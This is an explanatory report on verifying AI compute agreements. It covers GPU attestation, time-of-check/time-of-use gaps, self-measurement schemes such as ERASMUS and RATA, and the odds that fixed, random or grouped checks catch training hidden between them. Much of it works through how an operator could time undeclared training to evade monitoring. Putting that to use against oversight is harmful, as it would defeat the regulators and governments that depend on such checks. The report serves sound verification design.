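# Timing undeclared AI training between hardware checks

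## What hardware checks of AI chips can show

Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of specialised chips that run for months. A government that wants to limit such training, or two governments that want to limit each other's, can therefore set limits on chips and computation, which are easier to count than ideas or code. Someone has to verify these limits, but most of the checks that researchers have proposed examine a chip only occasionally, so operators could try to do forbidden training in between. Whether they would be caught depends on how often the checks happen, how predictable they are, and how much each one reveals.

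The operator is the party that runs the chips. The verifier is the regulator, inspectorate or foreign government that checks the operator's claims. Undeclared training is training that the operator had a duty to report but did not. Current rules mostly rely on self-reporting. The EU AI Act, for example, attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), but developers report the figure themselves. Ansari (2026) surveyed 20 possible mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found the same reliance on self-reporting in the United States and the United Kingdom.

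*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's job into two parts: confirming that declared work was what the operator claims, and confirming that no other large-scale work took place. For undeclared work, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sets the concrete goal of showing that chips the verifier already knows about are not carrying out a large training run. Showing this requires some account of all of a chip's time, because a chip doing declared work when checked may be doing something else an hour later.

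### How attestation works

The check that chipmakers have taken furthest is attestation, a signed statement by a device about its own hardware, software or activity. It was not invented for arms control. Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020), in *Remote Attestation*, review its use on small internet-connected devices, where the worry is malware, and describe the usual form as a question from the verifier and a reply from the device. On the data-center GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common AI chips) that NVIDIA makes, the procedure runs roughly like this:

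1. **Root of trust.** NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU at manufacture, where neither software nor the host computer can read it. Everyone has to take this component on faith, and all later trust rests on it.
2. **Measurement.** When the GPU starts, it checks that its firmware (the built-in control software) carries NVIDIA's signature, and it will run no other. The device also records a measurement: a short string computed from the firmware and settings, which comes out different if anyone has altered them.
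3. **Challenge.** The verifier sends a fresh request containing a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
4. **Signature.** The device combines the measurement with the nonce and signs the result.
5. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the signature, checks that the nonce is the one it just sent, and compares the measurement with a list of known-good values.

The reply consists of the measurement m, the nonce n, and the signature Sign_k(m, n), where k is the private key. Banks and colleagues explain that without the nonce, an attacker could collect a correct reply from a clean device, tamper with the device, and send the old reply when the verifier asked.

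A valid reply therefore shows that a genuine chip holding that key had that firmware and those settings when the challenge arrived. It usually does not show which computation the chip was running. In the white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) present it as an advantage that customers' existing programs should run unchanged once attestation has succeeded. For a verifier this is a drawback, because the same valid attestation could precede a training run or a permitted chatbot service.

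Attestation can also cover higher-level software. NVIDIA's evidence includes the central processor's measurements of the virtual machine, the sealed-off software environment where the customer's work runs. A verifier that knew and approved everything in that environment could learn a lot from these measurements. But general-purpose AI software can be used for many purposes, depending on the code and data it later receives. Ansari cites a judgment by Lennart Heim and co-authors that attestation cannot yet be used to verify workloads in detail without directly observing the customer's code or data.

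Part of the trouble is that NVIDIA built GPU attestation for a different purpose, confidential computing, which shields a customer's code and data from the owner of the machine. The customer wants proof that a rented computer is safe to use. In an agreement on training, the operator may own the machine and write the software too, and the party that needs proof is an outside verifier, so the shielding works against it. Nertney and Mandakolathur also place "sophisticated physical attacks" outside the scope of the design's protections, yet a state that wanted to cheat would have the chips in its own buildings. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could forge its reported location. The same theft would let an operator forge other attestations.

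### Four kinds of evidence

Attestations are one of four kinds of evidence a verifier might use. The manufacturer controls the signing key and the firmware, but the operator physically possesses the chip and can restart it or cut its connection. An attestation usually describes the chip's state only at one moment. However, NVIDIA's hardware prevents changes to the firmware after loading until the next reset, so if the protection holds, an attestation about firmware stays true until then. It still doesn't show what the chip computed in the meantime.

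The chip could also keep a log. In a proposal by Yonadav Shavit that Ansari summarises, firmware would periodically save a record of the model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for inspectors to examine later. The chip writes such a log under the manufacturer's firmware, and the operator holds it until the verifier collects it or the chip transmits it. A log can describe a period, but how well depends on how often the chip writes to it, since hourly entries, for example, record only one moment in each hour.

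Counter readings come from circuits that tally what the chip does. According to Ansari, NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, data traffic and power use. Some readings give only the current rate of activity. A running total is more informative because the difference between two readings covers all the activity between them, though it doesn't show when the work happened or what it was for. The counters' weakness is who controls the readings, since engineers designed them for debugging and made them accessible through firmware interfaces. Ansari rates them the weakest of three approaches to metering against a deceptive operator. Purpose-built, tamper-resistant meters would be better, but Ansari reports an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough.

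Performance counters also conflict with attestation on current hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that NVIDIA disables the counters in its full confidential mode because they can leak information about a customer's work. A development mode leaves them on, but a verifier who wanted both counter readings and the protections of full confidential mode from the same chip would currently have to ask NVIDIA for a different product.

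Measurements from the verifier's own instruments don't depend on the chip. Baker and colleagues discuss network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange, and analog sensors such as power meters. Either the verifier supplies these devices or both sides vet them. They can record for as long as they stay in place, so they are the most natural source of evidence about a period of time. They could also be fitted to chips that are already in use. But their evidence is less direct, since a power meter measures electricity and someone has to infer the computation from it. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually offer the greatest transparency, but they expect that it will be possible to circumvent both on-chip and off-chip methods until research makes substantial progress.

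### An operator that wants to look innocent

How strong the evidence must be depends on who is trying to get around it. Scher and Thiergart plan for well-resourced states, and Baker and colleagues for "states determined to conceal non-compliance". Such an operator breaks the rule only if it can still appear to comply. It will not destroy sensors or turn inspectors away, since a verifier may treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt. Baker and colleagues cite nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent for that presumption, and add that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation. In computer-security research, Banks and colleagues describe a similar adversary on a smaller scale, which aims to stay undetected during an attestation while keeping its hold on the device. Most of the protocols they review count a device that does not reply as compromised.

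If the operator must avoid suspicion, as assumed here, the hardware need not withstand every attack, provided that attacks leave traces. Ansari argues for this standard, tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, by analogy with International Atomic Energy Agency inspections. But the assumption leaves out a government that is willing to be caught, perhaps because it expects to finish its model before anyone can respond. Missing replies would also be more ambiguous than the assumption suggests, because chips in a large data center break down for innocent reasons. A verifier would need to decide how many missing replies to tolerate.

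An operator who must look innocent can still hide a training run in several ways:

- It can use chips that the verifier does not know about, in a secret data center or spread over many small sites.
- It can train on registered chips in plain view and disguise the signal, so that the readings resemble permitted work.
- It can hide in time, by doing permitted work whenever a check is due and training in the gaps, the stretches of a chip's time about which no check yields evidence.

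Of the three ways to hide training, only training between checks depends on when the checks happen. Finding unregistered chips is a job for registries, location tracking and intelligence services, and detecting disguised training is a job for whoever interprets the readings. If a sensor records continuously, an operator has no gap to train in and would have to disguise the training or use chips elsewhere.

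### Law and hardware in late 2026

Current rules and bills do not require checks of what chips compute. In April 2026, Ansari found no independent technical mechanism for confirming reported training compute in the EU, the US or the UK, and described international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. A 2023 US order required reports of large training runs, but another order revoked it in January 2025.

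American lawmakers are mostly worried about smuggling. The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track the location of advanced AI processors and notify the government of suspected diversion. Congress had not passed it by late November 2026, when the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee was urging it to do so (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). Several lawmakers want to attach this and related bills to the annual defense bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. One of the related bills would let the Commerce Department regulate the renting of chips in overseas data centers. That would govern who may use a chip but, like location tracking, would not show what the chip is doing.

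The Chip Security Act touches on timing in one place. The version that a House committee passed in March, as quoted in Rehman's (2026) blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, lists "periodic on-site audits" among the mechanisms that the Commerce Department could choose. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not require the visits to be random or at short notice, and that predictable visits would give a site time to remove the evidence. The objection seems fair based on the quoted wording, although the department could presumably choose to make its audits unpredictable.

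At the end of November, NVIDIA announced that non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, must install its Fleet Intelligence software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* explains that the tool verifies the identity and location of chips for audits by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and that NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalties for failing to comply. Remote checks of chips are therefore already happening at scale, though these ones are about where a chip is.

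Confidential computing on GPUs can protect jobs that span several of them. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described modes for up to eight GPUs on both Hopper and the newer Blackwell generation. The next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection to a whole rack, which VentureBeat gives as 72 GPUs and 36 central processors. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the system has entered production. Some of the policy literature is out of date on this point. Ansari, relying on earlier work, wrote in April 2026 that confidential computing did not yet support jobs on multiple GPUs.

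A rack is still much smaller than a training cluster. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium amount of compute that could join others in a distributed run, and 5,000 GPUs would fill about 70 of these racks. The abstract of an NVIDIA talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) mentions a solution for several machines at once, and calls it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one trusted system. Ansari's limit has therefore moved from the single chip to somewhere around the rack, and proof about a whole cluster remains harder.

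None of this changes the timing of attestation. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the exchange as "typically a one-time startup event", which suits a customer who wants to know a machine is safe before sending it secrets. A verifier who wants assurance about the following weeks would have to request attestation repeatedly.

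## The gap between two attestations

Suppose that a verifier requests an attestation from a chip at noon every day. Each reply describes the chip at noon, and the verifier learns nothing from it about the other hours. Those hours are a gap, and gaps can arise in four ways:

- Time passes between two attestations. The gap is then almost as long as the interval.
- Time passes between two readings of a sensor or counter. This may be a thousandth of a second or an hour, and a very short gap is useless to an operator who needs longer than that to switch jobs.
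- The verifier never samples some of the chips. If it inspects one chip in a hundred each month, each of the others has a gap of a month or more, however thorough the inspections are.
- The evidence existed, but it disappeared before the verifier collected it. If a log has room for one day's entries and the verifier reads it once a week, six days out of seven are lost.

These gaps need different remedies. Attesting every hour instead of every day still doesn't cover a chip outside the sample, and a faster sensor doesn't help if someone can wipe its memory. Lost evidence is a worry with current AI chips. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) states that even NVIDIA's H100 has no built-in sealed logging, and that a host computer with enough privileges can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. A verifier may also have to discard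 evidence because there is too much to store. Baker and colleagues estimate that a network tap that stored everything would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to keep random samples or analyse the data as it arrived.

### Compliant at both checks

A device can be compliant when the verifier checks it, do something else, and be compliant again at the next check. Computer-security researchers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) gives the example of sensors that measure electricity use in a city. An attacker could install software that reports false readings, then restore the proper software just before the daily attestation.

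They define the problem as a game. The verifier picks a starting time t0, and the attacker gets full control of the device's software. At a later time t_att the verifier sends a challenge. The attacker wins if the verifier accepts the reply even though, at some moment between t0 and t_att, the device's program memory differed from what the verifier expected. A scheme is secure against TOCTOU if any attacker with realistic computing power has at most a negligible chance of winning. Ordinary attestation fails this test because the attacker only has to restore the expected program and let the device reply as normal.

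Banks and colleagues use the same term for a different attack, replaying an old reply. A nonce prevents replay but has no bearing on what the device did before the challenge arrived.

Challenging a device at unpredictable times may not help either. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon point out that malware can erase itself when it detects the incoming challenge. For AI chips, the deadline for a reply therefore matters as well as the timing of the challenge. If an operator needs ten minutes to clear a training run off its chips and has an hour to answer, it can train until the challenge arrives. Baker and colleagues accordingly combine randomly timed challenges with a requirement for very fast replies, although they note that this may be incompatible with an air gap, which cuts a secure facility off from outside networks.

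### The arithmetic of a known schedule

How much would regular checks cost an operator who knows when they are coming? Assume that the verifier checks every τ, and that each check would reveal any training under way at that moment. Before a check, the operator has to save the training run, clear it from the chips and load some permitted work. Afterwards it has to load the training run again. Let c be the total training time that it loses per check. The share of the chips' time that remains usable for training is then

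usable share = (τ − c) / τ = 1 − c/τ

as long as τ is greater than c. Otherwise the share is zero.

The table below sets c at 10 minutes purely for illustration. The real figure would depend on the size of the model, the cluster and its storage, and on how much work the operator had put into switching quickly.

| Time between checks | Usable share | Time to finish a run that needs 90 days of uninterrupted training |
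|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 99.3% | 90.6 days |
| 1 hour | 83% | 108 days |
| 15 minutes | 33% | 270 days |
| 10 minutes | 0% | never |

Checking hourly instead of daily takes 24 times as many checks and, in this example, delays the operator by less than three weeks. More frequent checks have a large effect only when τ gets close to c. To take away half of the operator's training time, the verifier would have to check every 2c, which is 20 minutes here. A verifier that relies on a published timetable therefore depends on the operator being slow to switch. If the operator cut c to one minute, hourly checks would leave it 98.3% of its training time, and the verifier would have to check every two minutes to take away half.

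The formula treats all the chips as one unit that the verifier checks together. Large training runs usually need their chips to work in step, so checking different groups of chips at different times might interrupt a run more often than τ implies. This would help less if the operator could swap in spare chips while the verifier checked one group.

### ERASMUS: measure now, collect later

With ordinary attestation, a verifier who wants twice as many measurements has to ask twice as often. *ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) separates how often a device is measured from how often the verifier asks. The device measures its own memory on a schedule and stores the results, which the verifier collects later. The design is for small unattended devices and addresses malware that arrives and leaves between attestations.

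Two periods govern the scheme. The measurement period, T_M, is the time between two self-measurements, and the collection period, T_C, is the time between two visits by the verifier. A shorter T_M gives malware less time to come and go unseen, while a shorter T_C means that the verifier hears about an infection sooner. A measurement at time t consists of

M_t = ( t, H(mem_t), MAC_K(t, H(mem_t)) )

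Here mem_t is the content of the device's memory, and H is a hash function, which turns that content into a short string that changes if the content does. The last part is a message authentication code, a tag that only someone with the secret key K can compute. The verifier knows K, and on the device only the protected measuring code can read it.

The device stores its measurements in a ring of n slots. When the ring is full, the newest measurement overwrites the oldest, so the verifier has to visit at least once every n × T_M, where T_M is the time between measurements. For example, a device that measures itself every hour and has 24 slots needs a visit every day. If the verifier comes after 36 hours, the first twelve measurements will have been overwritten, even if nobody cheated.

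The storage needs no protection. Malware can delete or alter a measurement, but it can't forge a replacement without K, and the verifier knows from the timetable how many measurements there should be, so a missing one is evidence of tampering. Carpent and colleagues do require a clock that software can read but not change, because malware that could change the time could delete the measurement that detected it, set the clock back and leave. The device would then make a clean measurement with the same timestamp, and the malware could return and correct the clock.

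A fixed T_M has the weakness of any known schedule, since malware can learn when to be absent. So Carpent and colleagues also describe irregular intervals. After a measurement at time t_i, the device computes the wait until the next one as

T_next = L + ( R_K(t_i) mod (U − L) )

where R_K is a random-looking number generated from the secret key, and L and U set the lower and upper bounds on the wait. The verifier shares the key, so it can work out the schedule and still notice a missing measurement. Malware can't, provided that the device also hides its timer. The odds that this gives the verifier belong with random timing in general, which the next section covers.

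On a test board with a 1 GHz processor, measuring 10 megabytes of memory took 285.6 milliseconds and sending stored measurements took 0.015 milliseconds. On an 8 MHz microcontroller (a tiny computer on one chip), measuring 10 kilobytes took about 7 seconds, which is a long interruption for a device with a safety-critical job. Carpent and colleagues consider letting such a device abort a measurement and make it up later within a longer window. But malware could also abort measurements, or claim that every missing one was due to a legitimate interruption, so the verifier would need outside information or a policy to decide which explanations to accept. An AI operator with thousands of chips would have many plausible explanations for missing measurements.

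De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon have a more basic objection, which is that self-measurement still leaves gaps. They work out what it would take to close them on a small device. Suppose that the fastest malware needs 1 million processor cycles to arrive, do its work and erase itself, and that one measurement of 4 kilobytes takes 3.6 million cycles. To leave the malware no room, the device can spend fewer than 1 million cycles on its normal work before measuring itself again. The share of time left for normal work is then below

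1 / (1 + 3.6) = 21.74%

and the device spends almost 80% of its time measuring itself. Random intervals don't avoid this if the verifier wants a negligible chance of missing anything, since even the longest interval would have to be shorter than the malware's visit.

This objection seems much weaker for AI training. The result is so bad because a measurement takes longer than the attack. If a check interrupted an AI chip's permitted work for ten seconds, and an operator needed ten minutes to hide a training run and resume it, the same calculation would leave 98.4% of the time for permitted work. (These numbers are also only illustrative.) Malware may also need only one gap, whereas training a large model takes a great many over weeks or months. A verifier could therefore accept a fair chance of missing the training in any one gap if it was likely to catch it in another.

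### RATA: record the last change

RATA, short for Remote Attestation with TOCTOU Avoidance, is De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon's own solution. Instead of measuring more often, the device keeps a record of when its program memory last changed. The design has two versions, and the simpler one works as follows:

1. A small hardware module watches the signals that show when anything writes to memory, whether it is the processor or the separate circuit that moves data without the processor's help.
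2. When something writes to program memory, the module copies the current time from a protected clock into a reserved area called the Latest Modification Time, or LMT.
3. Software can read the LMT, but any attempt to write to it resets the device.
4. The LMT sits inside the memory that the attestation covers, so an attacker can't change it in the reply without invalidating the authentication code.
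5. The verifier checks that the program is the expected one and that the LMT is earlier than t0, the start of the period it cares about.

Suppose the verifier installs an approved program on Monday. An attacker replaces it on Tuesday and restores it on Wednesday. When the verifier attests the device on Thursday, the program is correct, but the LMT reads Wednesday. Restoring the program is itself a write to memory, so the attacker can't undo the change without updating the LMT.

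Many cheap devices lack a secure clock, so the second version uses the verifier's challenges instead. If program memory has changed since the last attestation, the hardware copies the new challenge into the LMT. Otherwise the LMT keeps its old value. For example, suppose the verifier numbers its challenges and the LMT holds 1 after the first attestation. If nothing changes, it still holds 1 after the second and third. If someone then changes the program and restores it before the fourth, the LMT will hold 4 after that attestation. This shows the verifier that a change took place between the third and fourth attestations, though not exactly when. The device must confirm that each challenge comes from the verifier, and the verifier must never reuse one. Otherwise an attacker could use an old challenge to set the LMT back to an old value.

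Neither version needs much hardware. Including the underlying attestation hardware, the clockless version added 3.8% to the logic and 4.8% to the registers of an unmodified microcontroller, and the version with a clock added 1.4% to each. RATA also makes attestation faster, because an unchanged LMT proves that the program is unchanged, so the device can attest just the LMT. A later overview, *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2024), reports that this takes roughly 50 milliseconds instead of one second on a device with 8 kilobytes of program memory.

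*CASU* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2022), a related design, blocks changes to the program instead of recording them. Its hardware prevents any change except updates the verifier has authorised, and stops the device from running code stored anywhere else, so the verifier doesn't need to attest the software between updates. None of these designs addresses physical tampering with the chip, and neither does NVIDIA's confidential computing.

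### What carries over to AI chips

The lessons apply fairly well to firmware. NVIDIA's GPUs already lock their firmware until the next reset, which is close to what CASU does. The remaining problem is showing that nobody restarted the chip with different firmware and then switched back. Baker and colleagues suggest a hardware counter that cannot go down and that goes up on every clock cycle in which the chip runs without properly signed firmware. As with RATA, two identical readings would cover the whole interval between them, however long. They also suggest having the chip hold in memory a password that the verifier supplied at startup, which the chip would lose if it lost power.

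If the records could sit in ordinary storage, as they do in ERASMUS, the lack of sealed logging on current GPUs would matter less, but the chip would still need a protected key, clock and measuring program. ERASMUS's fixed timetable also makes missing records noticeable. If chips instead issued a signed certificate for each job, as Baker and colleagues discuss, the verifier wouldn't know how many to expect. They propose that the chip keep a secure count of its certificates, or that the verifier compare the chip-hours on the certificates with the total that the chips must have worked.

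The larger difficulty is that these designs protect devices with a fixed program. The microcontrollers that RATA targets have about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory, and they run code only from program memory. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon can therefore leave changes to data memory out of their definition. On an AI chip, however, the same attested software can be used for training or for inference (using a finished model to produce answers). If an operator switched from one to the other, an LMT for that software would correctly show no change, so the verifier would miss the violation.

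Extending the record to all of the chip's memory wouldn't solve this, because permitted inference also writes to memory constantly. Recording when the model weights last changed might be more promising, because training updates them repeatedly and ordinary inference doesn't. But the verifier would have to know where the weights were. Baker and colleagues propose that the operator declare their location and that trusted system software check the declaration. They list as an open problem how to find weights and data that an operator has disguised.

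In their overview of small devices, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues rank the possible proofs by difficulty. The easiest is that the right program is present, followed by how long it has been there. Then come proofs that the program ran and produced a given result, that its instructions ran in a legitimate order, and that nobody corrupted its data. RATA proves how long a program has been present, but separating training from inference requires evidence about what ran. Research on this for GPUs is at an early stage. *WarpGuard* (2026), which attests the path a program takes through its instructions, describes the GPU side as having received comparatively little attention. Its prototype runs on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA board, and is designed to catch attackers who hijack a program, not owners who choose to run a different one.

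A verifier may not need that much detail. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes three tasks with different technical requirements: measuring how much computation took place, classifying the type of work, and verifying details of the model or its data. Classifying the work would often be enough to spot training in a gap. Scher and Thiergart mention doing this by reading the code, re-running some of the work, or classifying measurements of the chip's activity. The last method can work without any attestation. For instance, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) monitored a GPU's electric current continuously and detected all 188 episodes of training that alternated with declared inference.

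Monfared and colleagues try another approach for cases where the verifier trusts neither the host computer nor the GPU. The verifier sends the GPU timed puzzles, and slow answers suggest that it is busy with something else. They present the results as rough indicators of use, not proof. The puzzles come in rounds with gaps between them, and a slow answer doesn't show whether the other work was training or permitted inference.

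In the usable-share formula, c is the time the operator loses by hiding its training before each check. If an attestation covers only software that training and inference share, the operator doesn't need to hide its training, so c is zero. The operator can then train 100% of the time, even if the verifier requests an attestation every second.

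## Random timing and the odds of being caught

Timing matters only once a check can tell training from permitted work. The operator then has to train between checks, and its chance of avoiding them depends on how much it knows about when they will come. The percentages below are calculated from assumed rates, except for measurements taken from named works.

### One chip, three schedules

An episode is a stretch of undeclared training on a single chip. It lasts d, and the verifier checks the chip every τ, either exactly or on average. We assume for now that any check during an episode exposes it.

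If the verifier checks at fixed times that the operator knows, the operator can train between checks. Any episode that fits in the gap, including the time needed to clear the chip, has zero chance of detection. A better check doesn't help, because no training is running when it happens.

Now suppose that the operator knows the checks are a week apart, but not on which day they fall. As far as it can tell, the next check is equally likely to come at any point in the coming τ. An episode of length d covers a share d/τ of those points, so

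detection probability = min(1, d/τ)

This holds only until the operator notices a check, because it then knows the whole schedule. A patient operator would wait for one check before training at all. Paxson's *Framework for IP Performance Metrics* (1998), a guide to measuring the Internet, warns that anyone can easily anticipate periodic measurements, and can manipulate them if a component can briefly change its behavior during them. Raisanen's *Network performance measurement with periodic streams* (2002) repeats the warning, although even spacing simplifies some kinds of analysis.

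The third schedule has no memory. In any short slice of time Δ, the chance of a check is λΔ, whatever has happened before. Times like these form a Poisson process, and λ is the average number of checks per unit of time. To find the odds, cut the undeclared time D into n thin slices. Each slice escapes with probability 1 − λD/n, so they all escape with probability (1 − λD/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λD) as the slices get thinner. Therefore

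detection probability = 1 − e^(−λD)

The slices don't need to be next to each other. D is the total undeclared time, however the operator divides it.

With one check a week on average, λ is 1/7 per day. An average of 4.3 checks then occur during 30 days of training, and the detection probability is 98.6%, compared with 35% for three days of training. The table compares the schedules, and its middle column assumes that the operator never notices a check.

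| Undeclared training, with one check a week | Known fixed times | Fixed period, unknown day | Memoryless checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 3-day episode | 0% | 43% | 35% |
| Ten 3-day episodes, always on the same days of the week | 0% | 43% | 98.6% |
| 30 days without a break | 100% | 100% | 98.6% |

Weekly checks on a fixed day unknown to the operator are slightly more likely to catch one short episode than memoryless checks, which sometimes bunch together and leave long gaps. But if the operator runs ten episodes on the same weekdays, the weekly check falls within all of them or none, so an operator who isn't caught in the first episode runs no further risk in the other nine.

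The formula also gives the number of checks a verifier needs. For a 95% chance of detection, about 3 checks must fall within the undeclared time on average, and for 99%, about 4.6. Catching a three-day episode with 95% probability therefore takes about one randomly timed check a day on average. In the previous section's example, where daily checks came at known times, the operator could use 99.3% of its training time with no risk of being caught.

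If a check made during training recognises it only with probability q, the effective rate of checks falls from λ to qλ. With weekly checks and q at one half, the probability of detecting training within 30 days drops from 98.6% to 88%. *PowerAlert* (Fawaz, Noureddine and Sanders, 2017) describes a system with a much smaller q, a box that checks a computer for malware at memoryless times. Each check in the paper's simulation covered only 2,331 bytes out of 200 megabytes, so it had about a 1 in 90,000 chance of covering any particular altered byte. At one check a minute, malware that altered a single byte could be active for about six months before the detection probability reached 95%.

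Fawaz and his co-authors also simulated malware that switched itself off at regular intervals to try to miss the checks. It had to be inactive for up to 70% of the time to stay stealthy, though part of that figure comes from their assumption that the malware would hide for half of every cycle. Still, when the pauses are unrelated to the timing of the checks, they reduce the risk only by reducing the activity. An operator who paused training this way would face the same risk per hour of training as one who never paused.

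### Why moving the training doesn't help

An operator with many chips could also move its training from one chip to another. Random checks can make this useless too, if four premises hold:

1. The verifier picks a chip and a moment at random, and every combination is equally likely.
2. Each pick is independent of the earlier ones and of what the operator is doing, and the operator can't find out about it in time to react.
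3. A check that lands on undeclared training recognises it.
4. The training needs a fixed amount of chip-time.

Divide the chip-time of the undeclared training by the total chip-time in the period, and call the result u, the undeclared share. Each check succeeds with probability u, and n checks succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − u)^n

This formula does not include the operator's timetable. If an operator has 1,000 chips for 30 days and a training run needs 1,500 chip-days, u is 5%. The operator could use all its chips for a day and a half, 50 chips for the whole month, or all 1,000 for 72 minutes a day. In each case, a single check would have a 5% chance of catching the run, and 60 checks would catch it with 95% probability.

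For checks spread over time, this result is known as PASTA, short for "Poisson arrivals see time averages". *Poisson versus periodic path probing (or, does PASTA matter?)* (Tariq, Dhamdhere and colleagues, 2005) explains that the share of Poisson checks that find a system in some state equals, on average, the share of time the system spends in that state, because the system can't anticipate the next check. The paper also compares Poisson with periodic measurements of delays on Internet paths. The two medians differed by less than 1% in about 85% of sessions, so randomness made little practical difference there. It would matter more for checks on an operator, who would try to look good when checked, as an Internet path does not.

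PASTA concerns averages over many checks, so a small number of checks can still miss undeclared training by chance. *The Role of PASTA* also stresses that the property does not always hold, and that nobody has shown Poisson sampling to be the best choice when measuring disturbs the system and the disturbance has to be corrected for afterwards. A check that pauses a chip disturbs the system in this way.

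The same formula appears in research on spot checks of AI computations. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a provider that tampers with 100 out of 1,000 blocks of a computation. A customer who verifies 1% of the blocks, which is ten, has about a 65% chance of detecting this, matching 1 − 0.9^10. If the provider had tampered with 10% of a million blocks, ten random checks would still give about 65%, so the probability depends on the number of checks rather than the fraction of the work they cover.

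*SciCheck* (2026) tested the formula on forged training records, in which some segments of the claimed run had never taken place. The verifier re-ran ten randomly chosen segments that the other side couldn't predict. According to the formula, at most 35% of the forgeries should pass when 10% of the segments are fake, and at most 3% when 30% are. The measured rates were 31–49% and 2–4%. In 21 of the 22 forged runs that passed, none of the ten draws had landed on a fake segment, so almost all the failures were due to chance in the draw. These forgers claimed training they hadn't done, whereas an operator with undeclared training hides training it has done, but the odds of a draw landing where it would expose the deception are the same.

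If the operator spreads its training over a longer period, the undeclared share falls, but the verifier has time for more checks. Ten checks at an undeclared share of 20% give an 89% chance of detection, and a hundred checks at 2% give 87%. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, analyzes this tradeoff for a scheme in which inspectors examine random chips in every monitoring period. He finds that making a run up to 100 times longer by using fewer chips lowers the detection probability by less than 5%. Splitting the run across more chips than necessary never lowers it.

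### When the operator can count the checks

Inspectorates like to plan, so a verifier might promise exactly one check a week, at a random moment. This is much weaker than random checks that average one a week, because the operator knows that once a check has happened, there won't be another until the next week. An operator that waits for each check and then trains until the week ends gets, on average, three and a half days a week with no risk of a check. It could finish 30 days of training in about 60 days with zero probability of detection, compared with 98.6% if one check a week were only the average.

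Paxson explains the difference. If a memoryless schedule produces N checks in some period, their times are distributed uniformly at random over that period. A verifier can therefore fix N in advance and pick the times uniformly at random, and the result is equivalent unless outsiders know both N and the length of the period. An operator that knows both can count the checks as they happen and work out how many remain. To do this, it must also notice each check, which is easy when an inspector visits but may be impossible when the verifier reads a sensor silently.

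Limits on the wait between checks cause similar problems. If a verifier waits a random 2 to 12 days after each check, the average wait is still a week, but the first two days after every check are safe for the operator. An operator that trained only on those days would finish 30 days of training in about 15 weeks with no risk of being caught. ERASMUS's secret schedule also has a minimum wait. An upper limit helps the operator less. If the wait is anywhere from 0 to 14 days, the chance of a check on the first day after the last one is 7%, compared with 13% for a memoryless schedule. An operator that trained only on those first days would take about 30 weeks to finish 30 days of training, and would still have an 89% chance of being caught. Paxson objects to an upper limit because the next check becomes highly predictable when the limit is close.

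A memoryless schedule also has drawbacks. With one check a week on average, about one wait in twenty lasts longer than three weeks. That looks like negligence, although the operator can't know it is in a long gap until the gap is over. The number of checks in a year would also vary, typically by about seven either side of 52, so the verifier needs some spare staff. A simple way to run such a schedule is what Paxson calls geometric sampling. Every hour, the verifier draws a random number to decide whether to check, with a probability of 1 in 168 because a week has 168 hours.

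The draw must also cover every hour and every chip. If inspectors only come during a 40-hour working week, the operator has no inspections for the other 128 hours, or 76% of the week. Exempt chips are just as useful to the operator. Shavit expects that some chips will need exemptions at first, because they do other scientific work or because compliance would cost small users too much, and he limits his guarantee to the chips that the operator lets the verifier monitor. Baker and colleagues argue that a rational operator will cheat wherever the verifier is least likely to catch it, so a verification regime is roughly as good as its weakest part.

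### A hundred chips at the same moment

Once inspectors have reached a data center, it is cheap for them to look at many chips. But the extra chips may add very little information. Suppose that undeclared work fills all the chips 5% of the time, and that the verifier examines 100 chips at each of 10 random moments. On average, 50 of these 1,000 examinations land on undeclared work. At any one moment, however, all 100 chips give the same answer, so the verifier really has only ten tries:

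1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

If the verifier drew 1,000 chip-moments independently, the chance of missing everything would be 0.95^1000, which is less than 1 in 10^22. Both methods average 50 hits, but grouped draws produce hits 100 at a time and have a 60% chance of producing none.

Since large training runs usually need their chips to work in step, undeclared training would tend to fill many chips at once even if the operator weren't trying to exploit grouped checks. More generally, if the training occupies a share g of the chips during a share h of the time, then examining m random chips at one moment succeeds with a probability of about

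h × (1 − (1 − g)^m)

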